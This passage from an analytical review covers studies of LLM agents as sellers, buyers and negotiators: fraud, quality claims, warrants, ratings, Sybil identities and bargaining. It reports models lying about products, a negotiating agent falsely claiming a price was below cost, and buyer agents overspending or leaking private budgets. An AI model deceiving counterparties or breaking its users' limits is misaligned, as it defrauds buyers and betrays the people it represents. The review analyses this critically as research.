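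Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, earlier ran the one-round market with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its self-interested experts also planned to defraud consumers, and social objectives reduced the fraud. But without liability, no consumer visited any expert, whatever the objective, whereas GPT-5.1 consumers visited the cheap experts that maximised total payoff. Several other models, including GPT-4o, had trouble following the game at all. The objective has affected fraud in two models, but whether consumers visit experts at all may depend on the model. Stronger models might also interpret markups correctly, just as GPT-5.5 chose the right order sizes in the Kyle market when weaker models did not.

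In all of these simulations, the consumer had to guess the expert's objective. Erlei also tested making it public. In theory, a consumer who knows that an expert maximises total payoff can rule out undertreatment, because solving a big problem adds 10 − 6 = 4 to the total, while giving the cheap treatment instead subtracts 2. Overcharging remains possible because it leaves the total unchanged, but competition should then lower the price to 5 and leave the consumer with 5, the same as under liability.

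Erlei let human experts serving human consumers delegate their decisions to an LLM and choose its objective. Most experts delegated, and by far the most popular objectives were total payoff and self-interest. When consumers could see the choice, they favoured LLM experts with social objectives over both self-interested LLMs and human experts, and efficiency was very high even without a rule. When the objective was hidden, the gain disappeared. The experiment guaranteed that the published objective was the real one, and Erlei suggests that real markets may need regulation to make such disclosures credible.

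## Do LLM sellers lie about quality, and what stops them?

Someone who buys a used car, unlike a garage's customer, usually finds out how good it is, but only after buying it. Economists call such products experience goods. By then the buyer can't refuse the purchase but can still leave a bad rating, complain or claim compensation. A seller who expects this has a reason to be honest.

LLM sellers can lie. In a transcript from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro sells a used car that has done 150,000 km. When the buyer asks about the mileage, the model gives the listing's false figure of 90,000 km. It also describes two minor collisions as cosmetic bumps. The prompt was permissive and the incentive to sell was high, so the transcript shows that the model can lie but not how often it does. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), better-informed agents based on five models rarely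 lied outright but regularly misled the other side or withheld information.

Optimising models for sales can increase deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models for sales in a simulated market, and a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The models were deceptive even when instructed to stay truthful.

### What a lie earns

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated online marketplace called TruthMarketTwin. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, plays ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. In each round, a seller chooses how many products to make, their true quality and the quality it advertises. The platform sets the prices, so sellers can't compete on price. A seller's profit on each product is the price for the advertised quality, minus the cost of the true quality and any deposit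 the seller forfeits.

A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality product costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. An honest sale of a high-quality product earns the seller $8 − $4 = $4 and the buyer $12 − $8 = $4. If the seller delivers a low-quality product at the high-quality price, it earns $8 − $2 = $6, and the buyer loses $8 − $4 = $4.

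In half of the markets, sellers can also attach a warrant, a deposit they forfeit if their claim proves false. The deposit on a high-quality claim is $8, and a buyer pays $1 to challenge the claim. An honest seller gets the deposit back and still earns $4. A dishonest seller who loses a challenge ends up with 6 − 8 = −$2. The buyer receives the deposit and ends up with −4 + 8 − 1 = $3, almost as much as from an honest sale.

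If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, lying under a warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. This is less than the $4 from honesty when p is above one quarter. A buyer that receives a low-quality product gains $7 by challenging, so it should always challenge.

### Ratings with and without warrants

Buyers rated every purchase with a thumbs up or down, and everyone could see each seller's totals. The table shows the share of sales in which a seller passed off a low-quality product as high-quality. It also shows total profits and buyers' total gains per run, in dollars. Lei and colleagues ran each version five times. In three versions, they posted a message about financial pressure in the sellers' chat.

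| Message to sellers | Deceptive sales, ratings only | Deceptive sales, with warrants | Sellers' profit, ratings only | Sellers' profit, with warrants | Buyers' gain, ratings only | Buyers' gain, with warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 3.0% | 1,234 | 1,625 | 776 | 1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 1.5% | 0% | 1,506 | 1,584 | 1,432 | 1,584 |
| Price war | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1,449 | 1,530 | 1,351 | 1,450 |
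| Loan payment due | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1,543 | 1,575 | 1,447 | 1,565 |

Without a pressure message, warrants reduced deceptive sales from 46 to 14 per run and nearly doubled the buyers' gain. Most of the added gain came from higher output. Sellers made 149 more honest sales of high-quality products, which added $594, while the drop in fraud added $127. Sellers spent about 64% of their production budget with ratings only and 92% with warrants. Every listed product sold in both cases, so sellers could have earned more in either case by producing more.

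Buyers in this market had more than enough money to buy everything on offer, and did, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. The experiment therefore can't show how well ratings would work if buyers avoided badly rated sellers. A seller interested only in profit should have lied every time. Its budget of $18 per round pays for nine low-quality products, which earn $54 when sold as high-quality, or four high-quality ones, which earn $16 when sold honestly. GPT-4o's sellers averaged about $12 per round. The statement in their prompt that a better rating might attract more buyers may have encouraged honesty.

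It made sense for buyers to keep buying. With ratings only, about 83% of the products that sellers advertised as high-quality really were, so buyers gained $2.60 on average from each one they bought.

### Did the deposit deter anyone?

In theory, warrants work because buyers reject claims of high quality that come without one. Honest sellers then offer warrants at no cost to themselves, and dishonest sellers can't afford to copy them. But these buyers also bought products without warrants, so a dishonest seller could avoid any penalty by not offering one.

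No seller appears to have lost a deposit, since the reported totals include a full $6 profit for the seller and a full $4 loss for the buyer on each of the 14 deceptive sales. Either these products had no warrant, buyers didn't challenge them, or the totals leave out the penalties.

If sellers never paid a penalty, the prompt's description of the warrant may have made them more honest. The prompt explained in detail what a seller would lose by making a false claim under a warrant, while the prompt for ratings-only markets had no comparable warning. Lei and colleagues found more reasoning about truthful marketing among sellers with warrants, and they conclude that enforcement changes how agents reason. Giving the same detailed warning to sellers without warrants would show how much of the effect comes from the wording. Their conclusion does have some support from a 2025 experiment they cite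 by Mehta and others, in which warrants reduced cheating by LLM sellers who faced human buyers.

Deception was much lower when sellers received messages about financial pressure, but this result is harder to interpret. One message told sellers that a loan payment of $8,400 was due in seven days and that they had only $2,100. The messages didn't change any costs or prices. Sellers in these markets could also chat, and the paper is inconsistent about whether sellers in the markets without pressure could too, so the drop may have come from the chat.

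Warrants made almost no difference to deception in the price-war version, with 8.0 deceptive sales per run compared with 9.8. Lei and colleagues argue that a price war weakens warrants by reducing profit margins. But the platform's prices never changed, so only the message could have had this effect. The difference between the two figures is also small compared with the variation across runs.

### Lying before the ratings arrive

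Ratings deter a seller from cheating only if future buyers see them in time. TruthMarketTwin can delay them by a set number of rounds. With a two-round delay, buyers see no ratings in rounds 1 and 2, so a seller can spend its whole budget on fakes and earn $54 in each of them. The first bad ratings appear in round 3. In a ten-round market, the ratings from rounds 9 and 10 never appear, so the seller can also cheat in those rounds without consequences. It can escape the ratings in between by returning under a new identity, which the market allows after a certain round.

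Lei and colleagues asked every seller about such plans in each round and kept the questions out of the agents' memory. The table shows how often sellers chose the dishonest option in markets with ratings only.

| Opportunity | Sellers choosing to exploit it |
|---|---|
| Cheating in the final round | 100% |
| Taking a new identity after bad reviews | 63% |
| Selling low quality before buyers have any ratings | 43% |
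| Cutting prices to build a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Cheating while ratings are delayed | 16% |

These answers are weak evidence of what the sellers actually planned. The questions were hypothetical and offered two choices, one of which described the exploit. In the question about new identities, every seller read that it had many bad reviews for past fraud, whether or not this was true. Sellers also couldn't cut prices in this market.

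Sellers took a new identity about 11 times per run, and 26% of their listings were fraudulent. That was twice the rate in the other set of markets with only ratings and no pressure message, so fraud varied a great deal even under the same rule. People also exploit reputations they are about to abandon. Lei and colleagues cite an eBay study in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

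### One fraudster with nine names

A new identity is even more useful to someone who runs several at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this attack in a market where 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 steps. A single deceptive agent controls K of the sellers. It sells only poor cars and advertises them as better ones, using a different writing style for each identity.

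At each step, a buyer sees up to five listings with a description, a price and the seller's rating, and can bid on one or pass. The rating is the share of positive votes among the last ten, and every seller starts at 0.8. When the rating of one of the fraudster's identities falls below 0.3, a new identity replaces it and starts at 0.8. All sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Each combination ran three times.

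When the fraudster controlled 3 of the 12 sellers (K = 3), it received less than 5% of all revenue. When it controlled 9 (K = 9), it received between 10% and 17%, depending on the buyers' model. Both figures are well below its share of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. But they also traded less, with bids falling from about 10 per step to about 6. Some of this decline was unavoidable because the number of honest sellers fell from nine to three.

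The remaining fraud was expensive for buyers. A mint car is worth $50,000 to a buyer and a poor one $5,000, so a buyer who pays $45,000 for a car described as mint gains $5,000 if the description is true and loses $40,000 if it is false. The buyer breaks even on average only if the seller is honest 8/9 (89%) of the time.

### Why buyers underused the ratings

Honest sellers had almost perfect ratings, while the fraudster's identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues report that buyers didn't use this gap consistently, but they don't test why. The market's rules may partly explain it. The fraudster's average rating combines old identities with new ones, and a new one starts at 0.8, the same as an honest newcomer. The market also hides sellers' names, so a buyer who has been cheated can't recognise the same seller later.

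Buyers may also have misjudged what a rating implies. A buyer who treats a rating of 0.8 as an 80% chance of honesty should refuse the mint car in the example, even though the rating looks good. LLM buyers can also give a lot of weight to the description. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, showed four models an honest listing and the same listing with invented features added. All four preferred the dishonest version at least 80% of the time, and three did so almost always. But these buyers saw no ratings and had no way to check the features, so it was reasonable to choose the product that seemed to offer more. Comparing Karten and colleagues' markets with and without visible ratings would show how much buyers relied on ratings. The researchers ran both kinds, but they present results only from the markets with visible ratings.

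Karten and colleagues tried to help buyers by giving them a more detailed prompt. They warned buyers that some sellers lie, listed the normal price range for each quality level, and told buyers to weigh the description against the seller's rating and their own past purchases. With Gemini buyers and K = 6, this cut the fraudster's revenue share by about 30% without reducing trade much. Buyers, who had been losing heavily, almost broke even. Buyers can't use the price list to detect a fraudster who charges a normal price for the quality it claims, which may be one reason the prompt didn't eliminate the fraud.

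Karten and colleagues also trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, as a buyer, rewarding it for detecting fraud, making good purchases and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose modestly with training, from 88% to 92%, even though the market became harder as the number of fraudulent identities rose from three to about seven. The model achieved this without refusing every car.

The paper also claims that the trained 9B model beats all the frontier models it tested on a combined score. Half of that score measures profit and price stability, and much of it depends on a separate market in which firms undercut one another into bankruptcy. The score therefore doesn't show that the 9B model spots fraud better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

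### Punishing complaints without knowing the truth

Warrants work only if someone can establish whether a claim was false. Yang and colleagues consider a platform that can't do this and has only complaints to go on, some of them mistaken.

In one simulated market, LLM sellers write listings for real products and can add features the products don't have. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were invented, even though the prompt told them to be honest. But the prompts also gave conflicting instructions. One version made beating competitors the seller's only objective, and another told the seller to ignore generic disclaimers, so the fabrication partly reflects which instruction the models followed.

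The platform lowers a seller's reputation after each round by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is the share that the platform allows without a penalty. The seller's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1. The parameter c sets the strength of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for well-rated sellers. Reputation recovers a little each round, and sellers with a low reputation sell less.

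Yang and colleagues assume that 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and they set τ at 7.5%, so an honest seller incurs no penalty on average. If 17.5% of buyers complain, which is 10 percentage points above τ, then with λ = 3.6 a seller with no reputation loses 0.10c and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c. They also assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often when it misleads them. The harsher penalty makes up for these missing complaints.

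Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 89% when the platform forgave no complaints. The rule also balanced protecting buyers and sparing honest sellers better than any other policy that Yang and colleagues compared.

### When the penalty fails

The rule depends on misled buyers complaining much more often than satisfied ones. If a seller misleads a share f of its buyers, and a share d of those complain, the total complaint rate is df + 0.05(1 − f). The seller escapes the penalty as long as this is no more than 0.075, which allows it to mislead a share of

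f = 0.025/(d − 0.05).

If half of misled buyers complain, the seller can safely mislead about 6% of its buyers. If only 10% complain, it can safely mislead half of its buyers, and if 7.5% complain, it can safely mislead all of them.

A harsher penalty for trusted sellers doesn't solve this, because it applies only to complaints above the forgiven level. By setting λ = 3.6, Yang and colleagues assume that buyers misled by a top-rated seller complain about 4.6 times less often than those misled by a seller with no reputation. If 50% of misled buyers complain about the seller with no reputation, about 11% complain about the top-rated one, which could then mislead over 40% of its buyers without a penalty. Yang and colleagues chose the size of this effect themselves and leave measuring it to future work.

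The platform must also estimate how many complaints are mistaken. It bases this estimate on the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming that nearly honest sellers are the largest group. But the sellers in Yang and colleagues' simulations mostly invent features when lying carries no penalty. If nearly all sellers in a market did this, even the lowest complaint rates would include real fraud, and the platform would dismiss some valid complaints as mistaken. Yang and colleagues suggest using a lower cut-off when dishonest sellers are common, but the platform can't see how common they are. The formula also treats mistaken complaints as random, so a rival could damage an honest seller by filing false ones. Like any reputation system, it deters little if a penalised seller can start again under a new name.

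Within these limits, the penalty can reduce a dishonest seller's sales, but it barely made the sellers more honest. Their behaviour changed only when Yang and colleagues added a note to the seller's prompt, after its reputation had fallen, telling it that its last change to the listing was hurting sales and that it should reverse it. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that fabricated most. It fell by 17 points in GPT-4.1-mini and 34 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

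Yang and colleagues interpret this as honesty out of self-interest, because sellers that faced no penalty for lying kept lying. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect, so the interruption itself was not the cause. But only sellers that faced a penalty were told to reverse their last change, and they may simply have followed that instruction. A dishonest seller's owner also has little reason to add such a note.

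A platform that can test products itself can more simply score sellers on the accuracy of their quality reports. *LLM eBay* (2026) proposes a marketplace for specialised language models in which sellers report their model's quality before the platform tests it. A seller's score falls with the square of the difference between its report and the test result. If a seller expects a result of 0.70, reporting 0.80 instead lowers its score by 0.01 on average and reporting 0.90 lowers it by 0.04, so it does best by reporting what it expects. This holds only if sellers don't tailor their models to the test or coordinate with one another.

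### Letting the buyer's agent look first

Information is a special kind of experience good, because a buyer who has inspected it no longer needs to buy it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a buyer's LLM agent could read the information, decide whether to buy it, and forget whatever it didn't buy, which a human buyer can't promise to do.

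One study tested whether buyers choose better when they can inspect information before buying it. In its simulated market, buyers' agents had questions to answer and a limited budget to spend on passages from 725 research papers. Each question came with a passage known to contain the answer, alongside alternatives. When agents could read the passages rather than just their titles, Llama 2 70B bought only the right passage about 18% more often, GPT-4 about 17% and GPT-3.5 about 5%. GPT-4, acting as the judge, also rated the Llama 2 agents' answers higher for the same spending. Without inspection, those agents' answers stopped improving once they had spent about $50.

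In the simulation, the marketplace deletes what an agent doesn't buy, but a real seller would need proof that the agent had kept no copy. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) shows that if the buyer can use what the seller reveals without paying for it, the seller reveals nothing and no sale takes place. The paper proposes running both sides' agents inside secure hardware that protects the data from outsiders. *Conditional Recall* (2025) develops the idea of agents that can credibly commit to forget, and in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the hardware deletes all negotiation data if there is no deal.

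Inspecting a document helps a buyer judge whether it is relevant, but doesn't always show whether it is true. In Rahaman and colleagues' study, sellers offered passages from real papers and could not falsify them. A buyer's agent that reads an invented research result before paying may still buy it, and secure hardware would protect a fraudulent seller's data as well as an honest one's.

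## Who gains in bargaining when one agent knows more or runs on a stronger model?

When two agents haggle over a price, one can come out ahead because it has information the other lacks, such as the lowest price its own side would accept, or because it runs on a stronger model and draws better conclusions from the same facts. Giving the losing agent more information can close a gap in knowledge, but it won't help an agent that miscalculates.

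### A deal that both sides wanted

Suppose a seller's cost is 22.4 and a buyer values the good at 26.6. Any price in between would benefit both, but each knows only its own figure. The seller believes that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100. If it can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price p, it expects to earn

(p − 22.4) × (100 − p)/80.

The seller's expected profit is highest at a price of 61.2, where it is 18.8, compared with 3.3 at a price of 26. A seller who reasons perfectly therefore asks for 61.2 and loses half of all the buyers who value the good above its cost, including this one. These deals fail because of private information, even though neither side makes a mistake.

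In an experiment from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5.1 buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26, while a Claude Sonnet 5 seller asked for 45 and then 34. The seller told the buyer that 25 was below its cost, although its private notes put the profit at 2.6. This could have been a sensible bluff, since the buyer didn't know the seller's cost. But after the offer of 26, the seller could only accept and earn 3.6 or refuse and earn nothing. It mistakenly refused, again claiming that the price was below its cost.

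Claude Sonnet 5 also made the opposite error. In 13 of 270 negotiations between two copies of the model, it tried to accept a price that would have left it with a loss, even though it knew its own value or cost. In 11 of those cases, it recommended refusing in its written explanation. The program blocked all 13 deals.

### Does the informed side win?

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a buyer that knows more about demand than the seller does. The buyer resells the goods at 60 per unit, and each unit costs the seller 30 to make. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units. The buyer knows which, while the seller considers both equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, along with messages, for up to ten rounds. In the main experiment, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations in total.

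An extra unit costs 30 and brings in 60 if it sells, so it is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is at least half. The best order is therefore the average demand, which is either 80 or 40 units. The two sides then have about 2,161 to share if the order is 80 units, or 961 if it is 40.

A buyer with high demand may want to hide it. If the seller can claim 90% of the gains it believes exist, an honest high-demand buyer keeps 216. If the buyer poses as a low-demand buyer, it gets 40 units for 2,065, sells them for 2,400 and keeps 335, although the total gains shrink from 2,161 to 1,200. If the seller can claim only half, the buyer earns 1,080 by being honest and 720 by posing. By this calculation, the buyer earns more by posing only when the seller can take more than 80% of the gains.

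Each agent's payoff shrinks by a known percentage every round, and in theory the side that loses less from waiting can demand more. Impatient buyers therefore give the seller more power, so high-demand buyers should have posed as low-demand buyers most often when they were impatient. Liang and Xu classified the buyers' reasoning and found signs of posing in about 14% of high-demand buyers' turns, but the rate was lowest when buyers were impatient. The agents seem to have known the tactic but not when to use it.

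In this game's equilibrium, the two sides realise practically all the possible gains even though demand is hidden. The LLM agents realised 95.4%. The table breaks down the remaining gap of 4.56 percentage points.

| Models | No deal | Loss-making deals | Wrong quantity in other deals | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1.11 | 0.56 | 2.89 | 4.56 |
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
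| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3.43 | 3.59 |
| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 3.19 | 1.65 | 4.13 | 8.98 |

Since the equilibrium has almost no gap, these losses mostly reflect the agents' mistakes rather than an unavoidable effect of private information. But Liang and Xu didn't run a version in which the seller also knew the demand, so they can't show how many of the mistakes happened because demand was hidden from the seller.

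The baseline average also combines very different results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only reasoning model in the group, realised 98.7% of the gains, about as much as the flagships. Qwen2.5-14B realised 89.8% and GPT-4o-mini 84.6%. One side took a loss in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's deals.

Knowing the demand gave buyers little protection against bad deals. The buyer lost money in 109 of the 138 deals that left one side with a loss. In one, a buyer facing low demand offered 2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about 2,161, and described this as a small profit. The informed buyer had the harder task because it had to work out its expected sales, while the seller only had to compare the payment with its costs. Weaker models failed at the buyer's task more often.

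The flagships' advantage disappears once gains are discounted for delay. They took 3.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.75 for the baseline models and 1.25 in equilibrium. After discounting, the flagships realised 65.3% of the possible gains and the baseline models 65.4%. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, because a round between LLM agents takes only seconds. Delay would matter in practice if a person had to approve each offer.

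### Who kept the gains

The informed buyers kept 53.5% of the gains on average, compared with 45.2% in equilibrium, but their share varied widely by model. GPT-5.2 buyers kept 38% against a copy of themselves, while Qwen3-Max sellers gave away almost everything, leaving Qwen3-Max buyers with 91%. A difference in capability can't explain these splits, since both sides ran on the same model.

Patience mattered less than predicted. An impatient buyer facing a patient seller kept 40% instead of the predicted 13%, and a patient buyer facing an impatient seller kept 71% instead of 91%. The agents settled closer to an even split, which helped the less patient side.

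The flagship models also bargained with one another, in 1,440 negotiations. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, with 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept 60% as a buyer but only 27% as a seller, so a company's most capable model can still be a poor choice for one of the two roles. The ordering of the providers persisted when Liang and Xu removed the messages and left only numerical offers, which means a persuasive writing style can't fully explain it.

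### When one agent is stronger

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same company, as both buyer and seller. The table shows the buyer's share of the gains for every combination of the two models.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

Against a GPT-5.2 opponent, buyers lost 2.7 percentage points by using GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2, and sellers lost 14.4. As in Galanis's betting markets, much of a strong model's value came from being stronger than the other side's model.

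In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance with older models and consumer goods. Their agents bargained over electronics, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the real retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. Nine models played both buyer and seller against each other, over 50 products and five budget levels.

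To measure what a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 cases that ended in a deal under every pairing:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Change in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2.09% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1.10% |
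| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | −7.62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | −6.94% |

The 2% increase in price understates the weak buyers' disadvantage, because the two weakest got only about half the discount that DeepSeek-R1 obtained. Zhu and colleagues describe a weak seller as earning up to 14% less, but this is a fall in revenue. The cost of the goods stays the same, so profit falls by a larger percentage. A seller with a cost of 80 who gets 86 instead of 100 loses 14% of its revenue and 70% of its profit.

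### Overspending and giving away the budget

Some agents broke their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.8% as a buyer and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9% as a seller. GPT-3.5's rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. No other model exceeded 4.8% as a buyer or 2.1% as a seller. These rates are partly due to a deliberately hard test in which the buyer's lowest budget was only 80% of the wholesale cost. Any deal at that budget had to break at least one side's limit, so the right decision was to walk away. Weaker buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes kept haggling until the 30-round maximum.

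When the buyer's budget was 20% above the public retail price, several models sometimes paid more than that price, even though they knew it. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then based its offers on the budget.

Buyers also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. Across budget levels, the highest and lowest average discounts differed by almost nine percentage points. An agent should use its spending limit to decide when to walk away, but these agents seem to have treated it partly as a target.

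Zhu and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the exact rates in their study are out of date. Liang and Xu's results suggest that reasoning models rarely make deals at a loss, but that a stronger model still gets better terms than a weaker one. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also have successors by now, and Claude Sonnet 5's errors show that newer models can still try to accept bad deals.

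### What happens when agents know more about each other

Erdogan and colleagues tested whether revealing each side's private value or cost helps agents reach a deal, using ten models from GPT-5 mini to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each agent always knew its own figure. In one version it learned nothing about the other side, in another it learned only that a mutually profitable price existed, and in a third both agents learned both exact figures. Every version used the same 15 pairs of cost and value, and each side moved first once per pair.

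Erdogan and colleagues scored how evenly the two sides shared the gains, from 0 when one side gets everything to 1 for an equal split. If the seller gets a share s, the score is 4s(1 − s), so a 75–25 split scores 0.75 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36.

GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 reached agreement more often when they knew exact figures than when they knew only that a deal was possible, but one side got nearly all of the value. When negotiations could last four messages, GPT-5.1's rate of agreement rose from 70% to 93%, while the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about what a 94–6 split would score. With six messages, Grok 4.7's rate rose from 80% to 100%, and its average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

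The agent that moved first usually gained more. In a two-message negotiation, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first kept 69% of the gains when they knew only that a deal was possible and 97% when both sides knew the exact figures. As responders, they kept 27% and 0.4%, respectively. This is close to what theory predicts, because a proposer who knows the other side's limit can offer terms barely better than that limit.

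Allowing more messages often reduced this advantage. With exact figures, the average score of GPT-6 Sol's agreements rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six. At six messages, exact figures raised the combined score for agreement and balance in seven of the ten models and lowered it in GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

Giving the exact figures to only one side doesn't always help that side. In two-message negotiations, sellers who moved first earned more in all ten models when only they had the figures than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When buyers moved first, the informed sellers earned the same or less in nine of the ten models. A seller who only responds to an offer can't use the buyer's value to make a better one. But when only the seller was informed, the buyer also wasn't told that a profitable price existed, so the seller's extra knowledge may not have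 caused the loss.

### Prices that rule out good trades

In one auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price that they could not revise. For nine of the ten models, total gains were lower when the agents knew everyone's exact values and costs than when they knew only how the participants ranked by value or cost. Gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the possible total with Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97.4% to 62.1% with Grok 4.7.

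A buyer who values a good at 80 and a seller whose cost is 40 can gain 40 between them by trading. If each sees the other's figure, and the seller asks for 70 while the buyer bids 50, they don't trade and lose that gain. Full disclosure led sellers in every model to ask for prices further above their costs, and buyers in nine models to bid further below their values. In a smaller test with four models, giving exact figures only to sellers raised the sellers' share of the realised gains, and giving them only to buyers lowered it. A trader can therefore benefit from information that reduces the total gains when everyone has it.

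The results were more mixed when agents swapped several units of two goods. Showing them the other side's exact values instead of just its ranking of the goods lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. In the markets where the second agent had the most room to gain at the first's expense, showing exact values raised the second GPT-6 Sol agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points and cut the first agent's by 22.5. With ten goods, good swaps were much harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

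A mediator made better use of the exact values. Erdogan and colleagues gave them to a third agent, told it to maximise total gains, and had it propose a swap that the other two could accept or refuse. In the four models they tested, total gains came close to the maximum. Information alone doesn't explain this result, because the mediator also had a different goal from the negotiators. But the mediator did need the information, since direct negotiation worked better than mediation when disclosure was limited.

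The bargaining experiment used only 15 cost-value pairs, and a profitable price existed in all of them, so it could not test whether disclosure helps agents avoid negotiating when no deal is possible. The confidence intervals also don't account for variation in a model's replies to the same prompt.

### Buyers that take the first offer

Agents in a larger market can gather information by asking several sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this in a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers. One group of agents shops for customers, and another sells for businesses such as Mexican restaurants and contractors. Customers' agents don't initially know which businesses can meet a request or at what price, and businesses' agents don't know customers' budgets or preferences, so both have to search and ask.

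The best models came close to maximizing customers' benefit only when search worked ideally, and performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. Bansal and colleagues also tried to manipulate the agents and reported weaknesses across models.

A customer's agent that buys from the first business to reply gives up the chance to learn about other offers, so it has little basis for judging whether the first one is good. If customers' agents behave this way, businesses have more reason to invest in speed than in quality. However, the study used synthetic customers and businesses and dates from October 2025, so it can't show how strong the bias toward first offers is in current models.

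### Would people notice a worse deal?

In December 2025, about seventy Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them in an experiment called *Project Deal*. Once trading began, the agents acted without consulting the employees. According to Erdogan and colleagues, the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Without random assignment, people with more desirable goods or better instructions might also have had the better agents.

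Opus got better prices and closed more deals on average. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, according to a passage from The Decoder that Parekh quotes in *AI*. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* adds that the losers didn't notice.

Only one of the four markets led to a real exchange of goods, so at least one of the two markets that mixed models was hypothetical. Some participants may have judged a worse deal less carefully because they lost nothing by it. They also didn't know at first that Anthropic was comparing models. Even an attentive owner might not notice a worse deal, because someone who sells a snowboard for an acceptable price doesn't see what a stronger agent would have got for it. Anthropic could measure the disadvantage because it assigned the models at random and compared their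 results across the market.

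## Do LLM sellers reach prices above the competitive level?

When sellers post prices, buyers can't negotiate and depend on competition between the sellers to keep prices down. Fish and colleagues tested whether LLM agents that can't communicate compete this way. Their original results, from December 2023 and January 2024, use GPT-4 in the standard duopoly, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

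### Two wordings of the same goal

Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that could price well without a rival. As the only seller, it settled on the most profitable price in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. In a later test, GPT-4 found that price in 12 of 12 runs when it kept the notes it writes to itself, but in only 6 of 12 when the program erased them after every period.

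The duopoly experiment compared two prompts that made long-run profit the top priority and instructed the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The profit prompt added only an instruction not to do anything that undermines profitability. The undercutting prompt allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume.

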